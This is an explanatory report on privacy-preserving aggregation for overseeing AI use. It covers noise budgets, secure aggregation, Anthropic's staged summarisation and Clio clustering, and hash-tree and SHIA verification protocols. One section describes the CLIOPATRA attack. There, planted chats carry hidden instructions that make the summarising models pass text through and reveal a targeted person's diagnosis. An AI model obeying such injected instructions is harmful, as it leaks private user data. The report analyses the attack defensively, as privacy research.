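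√(10,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 96.

The method could plausibly return −50 or 250, so it is useless for a count of 104. It works better with more data. With ten million sessions and 104,000 flags, the standard deviation would be about 3,000, or 3% of the count.

A larger epsilon also reduces the noise, but it weakens privacy. *An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme* (Odoh, 2025) tested a local method with ε at 4. For randomised response, that would reduce the standard deviation from 96 to 14, but one session could change the probability of a result by a factor of 55. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes local noise for telemetry from AI systems that run on users' own computers. That approach would suit a billion devices much better than three deployers.

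One useful option between these extremes is for each deployer to count its own flags exactly, since it already has the records, and add noise to the count. The variances add up, so the standard deviation of the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of deployers, from 2.4 with three deployers to 14 with a hundred. Another option is for each of the two DAP servers to add noise to its share of the total. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that the published result then stays private even if one of the servers is malicious.

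| Who adds noise, with ε at 1 | Standard deviation in the total | Who sees exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted aggregator | 1.4 | The aggregator sees every deployer's count |
| Two secure-aggregation servers | About 2 | Each deployer sees only its own count |
| Three deployers | 2.4 | Each deployer sees only its own count |
| Each of 10,000 sessions | 96 | Nobody outside the session |

The second arrangement looks best for oversight. Barnes and colleagues explain that a private system typically needs both the cryptography, which hides the inputs from the servers, and the noise, which protects the result. However, a deployer that hid one or two flags could blame the discrepancy on the noise.

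### Spending the privacy budget

Each noisy figure about the same people reveals a little more about them. If an aggregator answered the same question a hundred times with new noise each time, anyone could average the answers and reduce the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.14, which would reveal the exact count. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons of separate releases add up. The total that the parties are willing to allow is called the privacy budget.

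Suppose that an oversight body wants 52 weekly totals and allows each person a budget of 1 for the year. Each week gets an epsilon of 1/52, and the standard deviation of the weekly count rises to

√2 × 52 ≈ 74.

A weekly count of 104 would be almost meaningless. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, would roughly halve the error, but the privacy guarantee would allow a tiny additional chance of failure, such as one in a million. With one report for the whole year, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 if each person were counted at most once.

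The privacy budget must cover all 52 weeks only if it is meant to protect someone who uses the system all year. If it is meant to hide single sessions, every week can have the full epsilon of 1, because a session happens in only one week. The weekly figures are then precise, but someone who watches them for a year could learn a lot about a regular user. The choice between protecting year-round users and hiding single sessions matters far more than the choice of noise, and a company might not mention it unless asked.

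Parties also have to divide the budget among the levels of an aggregation tree. If the oversight body wants a grand total, a row for each deployer and a row for each model version, every session appears in three published figures. If each level gets a third of the budget, the noise at every level has a standard deviation of 4.2, and B's five flags would be barely distinguishable from it. If all three levels also had to share a yearly budget across 52 weeks, the standard deviation would be 221.

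Adding noise only to the deployers' rows and then summing the noisy rows can save privacy budget, because calculations on figures that are already private use no more of it. For three deployers, this gives a standard deviation of 1.4 in each row and 2.4 in the total, which is better than dividing the budget between the rows and the total. With 300 deployers, the standard deviation of the total would be 24, and a separate noisy total would be worth its share of the budget.

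Someone has to track the combined epsilon across releases. If three state regulators each asked for their own noisy count with ε at 1, a person in all three counts could have a combined epsilon of 3, and the factor would be about 20 instead of 2.72. The regulators could avoid this by sharing one set of published figures.

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can also hide the inputs. It is an area of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. Vinjam and Narukulla give Intel SGX and ARM TrustZone as examples.

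Before sending any data, each deployer needs to know which program will receive it. The processor calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the program, and signs it with a key that only genuine chips have. In a check called attestation, the deployer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already inspected. The deployer then encrypts its data so that only the protected program can decrypt it. The program could add up the three counts, check the minimum group size, add noise once and release the result.

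The advantage is that the program can run any calculation. It could find the exact median of all 10,000 session lengths in one round, or compare lists of user IDs and count each person once. It doesn't need a second server, and the total needs noise added only once.

In return, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program's authors. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the chip's protected areas by measuring signals like timing and memory use. An exact median can also still reveal information about the people or companies behind it, so the program must add noise or restrict the questions, just as an ordinary aggregator would.

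Attestation proves which program ran, but not that its inputs were true. Barnes and colleagues suggest that some applications could skip validity proofs if clients run their software in protected hardware of this kind, because the servers could then presume that the clients are honest. That presumption seems too generous for a company that reports on itself. B might run the approved counting program unchanged on a log from which someone had already removed the flagged sessions.

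### Users' privacy and commercial secrecy

The employee who had the Tuesday session and their company, B, want to hide different things. The employee doesn't want anyone to know that the session raised a flag. B might not mind that, but it may not want competitors to learn that it had only 100 sessions all week or that its flag rate was five times theirs.

Differential privacy for users gives B almost no protection, because it is designed to hide one session while leaving facts about the group visible, and B's flag rate is a fact about a group. Noise could in theory hide a whole company, but it would have to be large enough to cover the company's largest possible contribution. Hiding whether C took part, with its 89 flags, would require adding noise to the total with a standard deviation of at least 126, which is more than the total.

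Secure aggregation has the opposite strengths. It keeps B's count from the servers and the oversight body, but it leaves the final total exact. That total could conceal each company's count quite well if it covered a thousand companies, but not if it covered only three. Some markets for AI models have only a few large developers, so this problem will not always go away as more companies join.

For most oversight, the better way to protect commercial secrets is to limit who receives the figures. A method that hides each deployer's figures would stop an oversight body from finding the one with the unusual flag rate. B could add a little noise to its pair (5, 100) to protect its users, then send it to a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, while the public sees only the total. A leak or a careless official could still expose B's pair, but not its whole log. Secure aggregation makes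 more sense when nobody is entitled to see the separate rows, for example if rival companies want to compare their flag rates with an industry average and no regulator is involved.

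## Can conversations be summarised in stages?

AI models can summarise conversations in stages, and Anthropic uses this method to look for misuse of its Claude models. The summaries can reveal patterns that nobody thought to count. But summaries can't be added up like numbers, no method of combining them guarantees a limit on the error, and a summary can leak what a single user wrote. For oversight, the summaries are most useful inside a company, where they help people decide what to count.

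### What a summary of summaries loses

Suppose three deployers each use a model to summarise the week's sessions in a paragraph, and the aggregator uses another model to summarise the three paragraphs. In two sessions at each deployer, an agent opened dozens of accounts on an online shop. Two sessions may be too few to be mentioned in any of the paragraphs, in which case the final summary will leave out all six. If somebody had defined a counter for opening accounts, the aggregator would have added the three counts and got a total of six sessions.

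The result might also change if A's paragraph is merged with C's before B's is added, or if the same model is run twice. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs of its analysis tool on the same data will group the conversations differently. No one can state an error limit like those for quantile sketches, because there is no agreed measure of how far a paragraph is from the truth.

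Counters have the opposite weakness. A user who asks an agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A filter that judges each session separately will probably pass all of them, so the count of flagged sessions stays at zero. Someone who reads descriptions of several hundred of that user's sessions side by side has a good chance of noticing a click farm.

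### Two stages and a human reviewer

The click farm example comes from Anthropic's own monitoring. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), describes how the company watches for abuse of "computer use", a feature that lets Claude operate a computer.

In the first stage, a model condenses each interaction (a prompt and Claude's output) from as much as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary follows a fixed structure that includes the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. Several hundred summaries fit into one prompt, so in the second stage a model reads a batch of them, usually all from a single user, and writes a report on the activity. The report describes the types of use and the possible harms, and cites interactions that illustrate them. It also includes a harm level, which Anthropic uses to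 choose which reports people should review.

The citations let reviewers check the report. If a reviewer agrees that it suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The model has instructions to flag specific harms and anything else that is plainly harmful, so it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives even though the instructions did not mention them. Apart from known testers' activity, the worst misuse that Sumers and colleagues report is a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

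Anthropic's staff tested the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from internal attack exercises. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", where "Mostly" allowed minor deficiencies. 96% of the summaries got "Mostly" or better for accuracy, and 98% did for completeness. The post doesn't give the number of summaries rated.

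These figures don't apply to the second stage. If 4% of interaction summaries are not accurate enough, a report based on 300 of them draws on about 12 bad ones. Those 12 might not affect the report, or its main conclusion might depend on one of them. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the user-level reports are harder to measure because they contain more abstract inferences. They found the reports "highly reliable" in practice but published no figure. The review process also tests mainly for false alarms. Reviewers open the original interactions after a report has flagged a concern, so they would rarely discover a harm the report left out.

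Anthropic gives all the summaries the same access controls as the original text. That is the right policy, because the summaries are much quicker to read than the logs but no safer to hand over. A few hundred tokens are enough to name the employee in B's Tuesday session, the contract and the other party to it.

### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a second Anthropic system, which looks for patterns across many users. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works like this:

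1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into k clusters. It assigns each answer to the nearest of k central points, moves each point to the average of its cluster, and repeats.
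3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
5. A model checks each description for privacy, and Clio removes the clusters that fail.
6. A model arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "Writing assistance" and work down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

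Cost is not much of an obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimate about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy by generating 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of chats about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the test chats and the analysis, and partly to overlapping topics. The 84% figure is more relevant to an oversight body, which is mainly concerned with harmful use. In a separate check of 200 real conversations, people judged 96% of the first-step summaries accurate. The most common fault was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation.

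A privacy test of Clio on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. The test defined private information broadly enough to include facts about a 15-person business. Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, however, because differential privacy is difficult to apply to free text.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the size thresholds and the privacy check in steps 3 and 5, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In this way, it found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

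Clio can also show where a safety filter makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average score in each cluster with the share that the filter had flagged. The filter wrongly flagged conversations about job applications and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. It flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. If B ran the same comparison, it could tell a regulator whether its 5% flag rate came from misuse or from a filter that wrongly flags conversations about contracts.

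Clio only identifies patterns across many conversations, so it can't prove that a behaviour is absent or find a single case of extreme misuse.

### Clusters that left the company

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside groups use the system for their own studies that year. The groups were a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received cluster descriptions and counts from about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves. The purpose was research, not oversight, but this is probably the closest anyone has come to sending staged summaries of conversations out of an AI company.

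Anthropic's staff read every cluster description first. They redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study and told the researchers why. They passed on most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around the safeguards. They also removed one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that its wording had produced misleading clusters.

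Errors like that are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data.

The descriptions also tend to exaggerate. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will report one, however minor. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". A regulator who received a large cluster with that title might open an unwarranted investigation. Anthropic therefore advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories for that purpose, and using the clusters to understand what each category contains.

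### Planting conversations to expose someone else's

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio with prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an AI model will process. Suppose an attacker knows a man's age and one of his symptoms and wants to learn his diagnosis. The attacker writes a chat that mentions the same age, sex and symptom, so that Clio will probably cluster it with the man's own chat. Hidden instructions in the attacker's chat tell the first model to pass the text on unchanged and tell the model that describes the cluster to include the disease.

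If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. If the man's chat joins them, the cluster has 50 members and Clio publishes a description; otherwise, Clio discards the cluster. The attacker can therefore use the size threshold, which should protect the man, to find out whether somebody else's chat is in the cluster.

The main test mixed made-up medical chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of the 100 targets, while a model that guessed from the known facts alone was right for 22%. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a matching description contained a disease, answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" seems to come from the cautious attack on Qwen, a family of open models that Clio's instructions weren't designed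 for.

The attack gets harder as the data grows. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it worked for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. But it still produced no wrong answers, and 2% of a large number of patients is a lot of people.

These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, which Annamalai and colleagues examined separately. They gave the checking model 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. It rejected none and gave more than half the top privacy score, often because they contained no names. Human reviewers might do better, but a disguised version of the attack produces descriptions that appear to be about writing a paper on the link between covid-19 and the disease.

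Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It now considers planted conversations possible, but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward" because an attacker wouldn't know the questions or dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to get through random sampling and human review. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with the clusters from the 2026 studies. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't cover an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knows a study's design and plants conversations to suit it.

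For occasional studies, Anthropic has the stronger argument, mainly because of the sampling. If a study used one conversation in 400, the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. A regulator's weekly report would be much easier to attack because everyone would know the questions and the dates, and if the report covered every session, there would be no protection from sampling.

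### When the summary quotes its sources

A badly designed summary can leak information even without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations, planted traceable strings such as fake email addresses in many of them, and grouped the conversations into 54 clusters. Mehta then used a deliberately risky program that described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

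Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 (96.2%) leaked at least one. But each description quoted just a few conversations, so only 2.8% of the planted strings leaked, and any one person's risk of exposure was fairly small.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern matching to remove email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings. The leaks fell to zero, but 41% of the clusters were lost. Pattern matching probably prevented most of the leaks, since the clusters left after withholding still contained 1,699 planted strings. Some of the patterns were written to match the planted strings, which makes the result less impressive, and none would catch a phrase like "the only dentist in the village". Mehta didn't test Clio, which writes its descriptions from short answers rather than quotations, so the 96.2% figure can't be used to estimate Clio's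 leak rate.

### Descriptions with a formal guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds differential privacy to a system like Clio. The main change is that the model writing the published descriptions never receives the conversations or their summaries.

Urania groups the conversations with a version of k-means that adds noise to the cluster centres. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and drops the small clusters. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes each cluster's description from those keywords alone. Because the keywords are already private, this model cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, even if it ignores its instructions.

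The total epsilon across all steps, including building the keyword list, ranged from 5 in the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tested to 17 in the loosest. Even at 5, one conversation could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 150. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, not to all of a user's conversations together.

The loss of detail was severe. Liu and colleagues measured the share of topics from an ordinary Clio-like system that Urania also found.

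| Setting | Total epsilon | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Loosest | 17 | 72% |
| Strictest | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the loosest setting to 300 in the strictest. Most of the loss comes from the noise, since keywords without noise still captured 91% of the topics. Descriptions also became vague. For example, the ordinary system put a conversation about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

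An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, but I wouldn't give that much weight. In a separate test, the judge rated both systems' descriptions below 1.4 out of 5 on average, and Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the missing detail.

Urania does resist planted conversations better. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked it with epsilon at 25 and Claude models, the attacker's answers were right only 48% of the time, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. On paper, an epsilon of 25 guarantees almost nothing, so the noise helped more than the theory promises. (Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both papers.)

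### Running the model in protected hardware

Urania protects the published descriptions, but the company's staff could still read the intermediate summaries of individual conversations. In 2025, Google described a system that prevents this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware discussed in the previous section. Phones send the system encrypted data, one of Google's open Gemma models sorts each item into categories, and the system releases only differentially private totals. Google has used it to study how people use Recorder, its transcription app for Pixel phones.

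This would do little for B, which already has its own logs, but it could be more useful to an aggregator. A click farm that spread its work across A, B and C might look harmless at each, and none would want to show its sessions to the others. A program in protected hardware could compare all 10,000 sessions and release only the number of sessions that fit the pattern. The hardware can't stop a planted instruction from misleading the model, so the program should restrict the model to a fixed list of answers.

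### What could leave the company

| Output | Where it could go | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of one session | Nowhere | It can contain the most sensitive parts of the original |
| Report on one user, with citations | Nowhere, but outside evaluators could read it at the company | It describes one person's activity |
| Clusters without size thresholds | Nowhere, but outside evaluators could read them at the company | Staff can trace them to accounts |
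| Clusters with size thresholds, after human review | A regulator with a duty of confidentiality | There is no formal guarantee, and their sizes are unreliable |
| Urania's descriptions | The public, if epsilon is low | They are private but vague |
| Noisy counts in fixed categories | A regulator or the public | Companies can add them together, and the size of the noise is known |

Fixed categories keep far more detail than Urania for the same privacy. If each conversation belongs to exactly one category, removing it changes only one count. With epsilon at 1, a company could therefore publish counts for hundreds of categories, each with noise of about 1.4. The sorting model's mistakes would usually matter more than this noise, but reviewers can measure and correct for them as they would for a safety filter. Annamalai and colleagues say that OpenAI already studies ChatGPT use with fixed labels,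 up to 333 for each question, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. They still see a risk for people whose conversations get rare labels.

The regulator would draw its categories from the free-text summaries. If B's staff found a click farm in a report on one user, B could describe the pattern to the regulator in a sentence, without mentioning the user. The regulator could then define a category for it and ask A, B and C to count matching sessions from the following week.

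## How can an overseer detect that a total was altered on the way?

An oversight body can detect an altered total if the aggregator has to commit to the figures behind it before anyone checks them. The oversight body can then check a random sample of those figures, which will catch large changes. Alternatively, every source can check that its own figure went into the total, which will catch any change to an honest source's figure. Neither method can show whether the sources told the truth. Both come from research on sensor networks, and no AI regulator seems to use either.

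### Why a signature is not enough

Chan and colleagues separate input falsification, such as B reporting no flags instead of five, from aggregation manipulation, such as an aggregator changing an honest total of 104 to 14, because the two need different defences. Only B has its records, so nobody else can catch its lie without some idea of what the figure should be. An aggregator works with figures sent by other parties, who can object.

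The usual protection for a message is a digital signature, a code that only the sender can produce and that stops matching if anyone changes a character. B can sign "5 of 100", but the aggregator replaces B's message with the total "104 of 10,000", which none of A, B or C has signed. The aggregator can sign the total, but this proves only who sent it. Requiring B's signature to remain valid all the way to the oversight body would prevent tampering, but it would also prevent the aggregator from legitimately adding B's count to the others.

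With three deployers, the aggregator can forward the three signed rows along with the total, and the oversight body can add them up again. Another simple method is to have extra aggregators, called witnesses, receive the same rows and sign their own totals. The oversight body accepts the figure if most of them agree, so someone altering the total would have to corrupt a majority. More complex methods are worthwhile only when there are too many rows to forward or when the oversight body isn't supposed to see them.

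### Commitments and hash trees

A commitment fixes a figure so that its owner can't change it later without being caught. It uses a cryptographic hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that a deployer checks in attestation. A small change in the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If B sends a hash of its count on Monday and reveals the count on Friday, the oversight body can hash the revealed count and check that it matches Monday's hash.

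If B's count is small, anyone could find it by hashing every number from 0 to 100 and checking which result matches B's hash. B should therefore attach a long random number to its count before hashing, and reveal both on Friday.

A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle proposed in 1979, commits to a list with a single hash. Suppose the list has four records. The aggregator hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get p, and h₃ and h₄ together to get q. It then hashes p and q together to get the root, which it sends to the oversight body.

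To prove that a record is third on the list, the aggregator sends the record, h₄ and p. The oversight body hashes the record to get h₃, hashes h₃ with h₄ to get q, and hashes p with q. If the result matches the root it already has, the record was in third place when the aggregator committed. For a list of 10,000 records, the proof needs at most 14 hashes, less than 500 bytes in total.

### Checking a random sample

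*SIA* (Secure Information Aggregation; Przydatek, Song and Perrig, 2003) uses hash trees to check an aggregator that might be dishonest. Its method, aggregate-commit-prove, has three stages. First, the aggregator collects readings from the sensors and calculates the result. It then sends a distant server the result and the root of a hash tree over all the readings. Finally, the server asks for readings at random positions, and the aggregator must supply each one with its proof and a code from the sensor that took the reading.

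The server must choose the positions after it has the root. If the aggregator had them in advance, it could leave those readings alone and change the rest.

For AI oversight, the aggregator could hold one signed line for each of the 10,000 sessions, with an ID, a length and a flag. Suppose that it altered h of the N lines before committing. A random draw misses the altered lines with probability 1 − h/N, so the chance that m draws catch at least one is

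1 − (1 − h/N)^m.

| Altered records out of 10,000 | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 3% | Nearly every record |

The formula allows the same record to come up twice, and ruling that out improves the chance of detection only slightly. Spot checks are good at catching widespread fraud but can miss a few altered records. Because flagged sessions are rare, an aggregator may not need to change many records to hide them. If it marked B's five flagged sessions as harmless, 300 checks would miss the change 86% of the time.

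### Checking a median

SIA can also check a median. The aggregator has to sort the list by session length, breaking ties by session ID, before committing to it. The oversight body asks for the middle record and confirms that it matches the reported median. It then draws records from other positions at random and checks that those in the first half of the list are shorter than the median and those in the second half are longer.

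Suppose the aggregator reports a median of 6 minutes when the true one is about 4.5. In the histogram used earlier, 7,304 of the 10,000 sessions lasted less than 6 minutes. Only 5,000 records fit in the first half, so about 2,300 of these shorter sessions must be in the second half, which should contain only sessions of 6 minutes or more. Each random draw has a 23% chance of finding one of these misplaced sessions, and a dozen draws would reveal the false median about 96% of the time. If the reported median is only 100 places from the true one in the sorted records, 100 draws have at least a 63% chance of catching the error, and 300 draws have a 95% chance.

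An aggregator could still cheat by listing one long session several times and leaving out some short ones, since every copy would have a valid signature. The list therefore has to be in order, so that copies sit next to each other and the oversight body will find them if it compares enough pairs of neighbours. To test the order, the oversight body picks random records and searches for each by repeatedly halving the list. If many records are out of place, some of these searches will fail.

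The ordering test takes many requests. Under the limits Chan and colleagues give, it takes about 1,200 searches to be 95% sure of noticing that more than 1% of the list is out of order. With 10,000 records, each search looks at up to 14 of them, so the oversight body would make almost 17,000 requests, more than it would need to get the whole list. With a billion records, it would make about 36,000 requests, but a random sample of 18,400 authenticated records would estimate the median just as closely. The ordering test needs fewer requests than sampling only if the oversight body wants much finer precision, such as a tenth of a percentage point.

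A sorted list also helps check a histogram. If the aggregator reports that 1,130 sessions lasted less than two minutes, record 1,130 should be under two minutes and record 1,131 should not. Once the oversight body has tested the order, it can check a histogram with six buckets by looking at the two records next to each of the five boundaries, ten in all. Przydatek and colleagues use a similar idea to verify an average, which the server can recompute from the number of times each value occurs.

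All these checks can miss small changes to a total. Przydatek and colleagues say that proving a result to the server with no chance of error would take almost as much data as sending all of the data.

### Letting every source check its own figure

In 2006, Haowen Chan, Adrian Perrig and Dawn Song published a protocol that gives the checking to the sources. A source doesn't need a sample, because it already knows which figure to look for. The protocol's name is SHIA, for Secure Hierarchical In-Network Aggregation, and it works on a tree with any number of levels:

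1. The oversight body announces its question with a new random number, so that nobody can reuse last week's answers.
2. Each source sends up a label with its name and its figure. An aggregator adds the figures it receives and creates a new label. This contains the number of sources so far, the subtotal, and a hash of the random number, the count, the subtotal and all the labels from below.
3. The top label reaches the oversight body, which sends it back to every source in a form that the aggregators can't change. Otherwise an aggregator could show each source a different version.
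4. Each source also receives the labels that were combined with its own branch at every level. Starting from its own figure, it redoes each addition and each hash up to the top.
5. If everything matches, the source sends a confirmation code. The oversight body accepts the total only if every source has confirmed.

In the basic version of the protocol, aggregators always combine whatever they receive. Suppose an industry association adds A's 10 flags to C's 89 and gets 99. A contractor is then supposed to add B's 5 and report 104 to the oversight body, but it wants to drop B's flags and report 99. It could try this in several ways, but B would catch all of them.

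| What the contractor commits to | Why B refuses to confirm |
|---|---|
| A total of 99, with 99 and 5 as the inputs | The inputs add up to 104 |
| A total of 99, with B's figure changed to 0 | B's own label contains a 5, so B's hash doesn't match the top label |
| A total of 99, with B left out | No set of labels leads from B's figure to the top |
| A total of 99, with 99, 5 and an invented −5 as the inputs | One of the inputs is negative |

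In the second case, A and C would confirm because their own figures are unchanged and the additions are correct. Only B would notice the change, so the oversight body needs confirmation from everyone.

The last case shows why SHIA forbids negative figures. The contractor can't hide the −5 lower down, because A and C apply the same rule to the labels they receive. Any branch that cancelled B's flags would have a negative subtotal, and at least one honest source would see that subtotal.

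The rule against negative figures stops an aggregator from making the total too low, but the aggregator could still inflate it with invented flags. SHIA prevents this with a second sum. Each source has a fixed ceiling, such as 10,000 flags, and also reports how far below the ceiling it is. For A, B and C these figures are 9,990, 9,995 and 9,911, a total of 29,896. The two totals must add up to three times the ceiling, and 104 + 29,896 is 30,000. If the contractor raised the flags to 110, it would have to lower the other sum by 6, and the sources would catch that just as they would catch a missing flag. The oversight body has to know in advance how many sources there are, or only the protection against a low total works.

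### Combining the confirmations

Thousands of separate confirmations would undo much of the saving from aggregation, so SHIA merges them. Each source makes its code from the random number, the word "OK" and a secret key it shares with the oversight body. An aggregator combines the codes with XOR, which writes a 1 in each position where an odd number of codes have a 1, and a 0 elsewhere.

With codes of four binary digits, A might send 0110, B 1011 and C 1100, which combine to 0001. The oversight body knows all three keys, so it can calculate the same result and compare. If B refuses, the contractor has only A's and C's codes, which combine to 1010. Without B's key, the contractor can only guess B's code, with a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Real codes are long enough that a guess would almost certainly fail.

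### What the protocol guarantees

In *Efficient and Robust Secure Aggregation for Sensor Networks*, Haghani, Papadimitratos and colleagues state the guarantee exactly. An accepted total is the sum of the figures that the honest sources sent, plus one figure within the permitted range for each dishonest source. Altering subtotals therefore gives an aggregator no advantage over having its own sources lie about their inputs.

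If A, B and C are all honest, the oversight body can accept only 104. If A is working with the contractor, the accepted total could be anything from 94 to 10,094. But A could produce any of those totals without the contractor's help, by reporting a number between 0 and 10,000. A lower ceiling on reported numbers would reduce how far A could distort the total.

How much a source can gain by lying also depends on the statistic. If B made up the lengths of all its 100 sessions, and the limit for each was one day, it could move the average length of the 10,000 sessions by up to 14.4 minutes, when the true average is about 5 minutes. It could move the median by at most 100 places, or about four seconds in the earlier histogram. A single false figure could determine the maximum. An oversight body that distrusts its sources should therefore prefer medians and counts to averages and maximums.

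SHIA can verify other statistics because they reduce to sums. For a count, each source contributes 1 if it meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. An average is one verified sum divided by another. A median can be checked with two counts, so the aggregator can take its proposed median from an unverified sketch. At least half of the values must be at or below the proposed median, and no more than half may be below it.

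### The cost of checking

The amount each source must recompute depends on the number of steps between it and the top. If 10,000 aggregators formed a chain, the farthest source would recompute thousands of steps. The full version of SHIA avoids this by combining two branches only when they cover the same number of sources. Aggregators pass other branches upward separately until there is a branch of equal size to combine them with. With 10,000 sources, none would recompute more than 13 additions.

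Chan and colleagues report that the amount of data on the busiest link grows with (log n)², where n is the number of sources. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, that is about 180 units for 10,000 sources and 400 for a million. Frikken and Dougherty later rearranged the tree, which reduced the growth to log n. If the sources sent every figure to the oversight body, a link near the top would carry up to n messages.

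The extra round of communication would matter more to companies than the amount of data, as with the repeated questions for finding a median. Each company has to stay available after it reports, check the top label and reply before the oversight body can publish anything.

### One party can block the result

SHIA's biggest practical weakness is that a single party can stop the oversight body from getting any total. B could refuse to confirm a correct result, or an aggregator could spoil the combined code. The oversight body would know the code was wrong but not who was responsible, and it couldn't rule out an accident, since a lost message has the same effect.

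The simplest fallback is to ask every source for its signed figure whenever a round fails. This always works, but an attacker who spoils every round can force the oversight body to collect all the figures each time. Haghani and colleagues therefore designed a way to find the culprits. After a failed round, each source that was satisfied with the total sends a signed confirmation. The source's aggregator puts this confirmation inside its own signed message, and each aggregator further up the tree does the same with the messages it receives. If nothing arrives from a source, the aggregator notes this in its message.

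The server opens the envelopes one at a time until it finds a missing or faulty one. It then marks both the party that should have sent it and the party directly above it in the tree, because it can't tell whether the first never sent it or the second discarded it. If this finds nobody, the server searches for a party that spoiled the combined code. It then builds a new tree without the marked parties. Each dishonest party can spoil at most one round, though an honest neighbour may be removed with it.

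Excluding parties makes sense for broken sensors but would be a bad rule for companies. A contractor wanting to keep B's flags out of the total could discard B's confirmation and get both of them excluded. A deployer with embarrassing figures might want to be left out. A regulator should instead require the signed figure from anyone who hasn't confirmed, and fine those that don't send it. With a few hundred deployers, this would take a short file and some phone calls, so blocking is a much weaker objection here than in a sensor network.

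SDAP, another method that Chan and colleagues describe, checks selected branches of the tree instead of requiring everyone to confirm. It splits the tree into random groups, and each group's leader sends a signed subtotal to the base station (the sensor network's equivalent of the oversight body). The base station then probes the groups, sending more probes to those whose figures look unusual. Each probe starts at the top of a group and follows one branch at a time, with a higher chance of taking branches that contributed more to the total. If A, B and C were in one group, a probe of their flags would reach C about 86% of the time, A 10% and B 5%.

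This works well against inflated figures, which attract more probes, but poorly for a regulator who fears that someone is hiding flags. If an aggregator changed B's 5 to 0, no probe would ever reach B. Choosing branches by their number of sessions instead would send only 1% of the probes there. The search for unusual groups could also miss B. Its true flag rate of 5% stands out, but a false rate of 1% would match A's and C's.

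### Sources that belong to the aggregator

A confirmation proves only that someone with the right key approved the total. If the contractor also owned C, it could make C confirm anything. SHIA would still protect the 15 flags from A and B, but the contractor could report any number in place of the other 89. A large AI developer could easily be in this position if it collected figures from its customers and added those from its own chat app.

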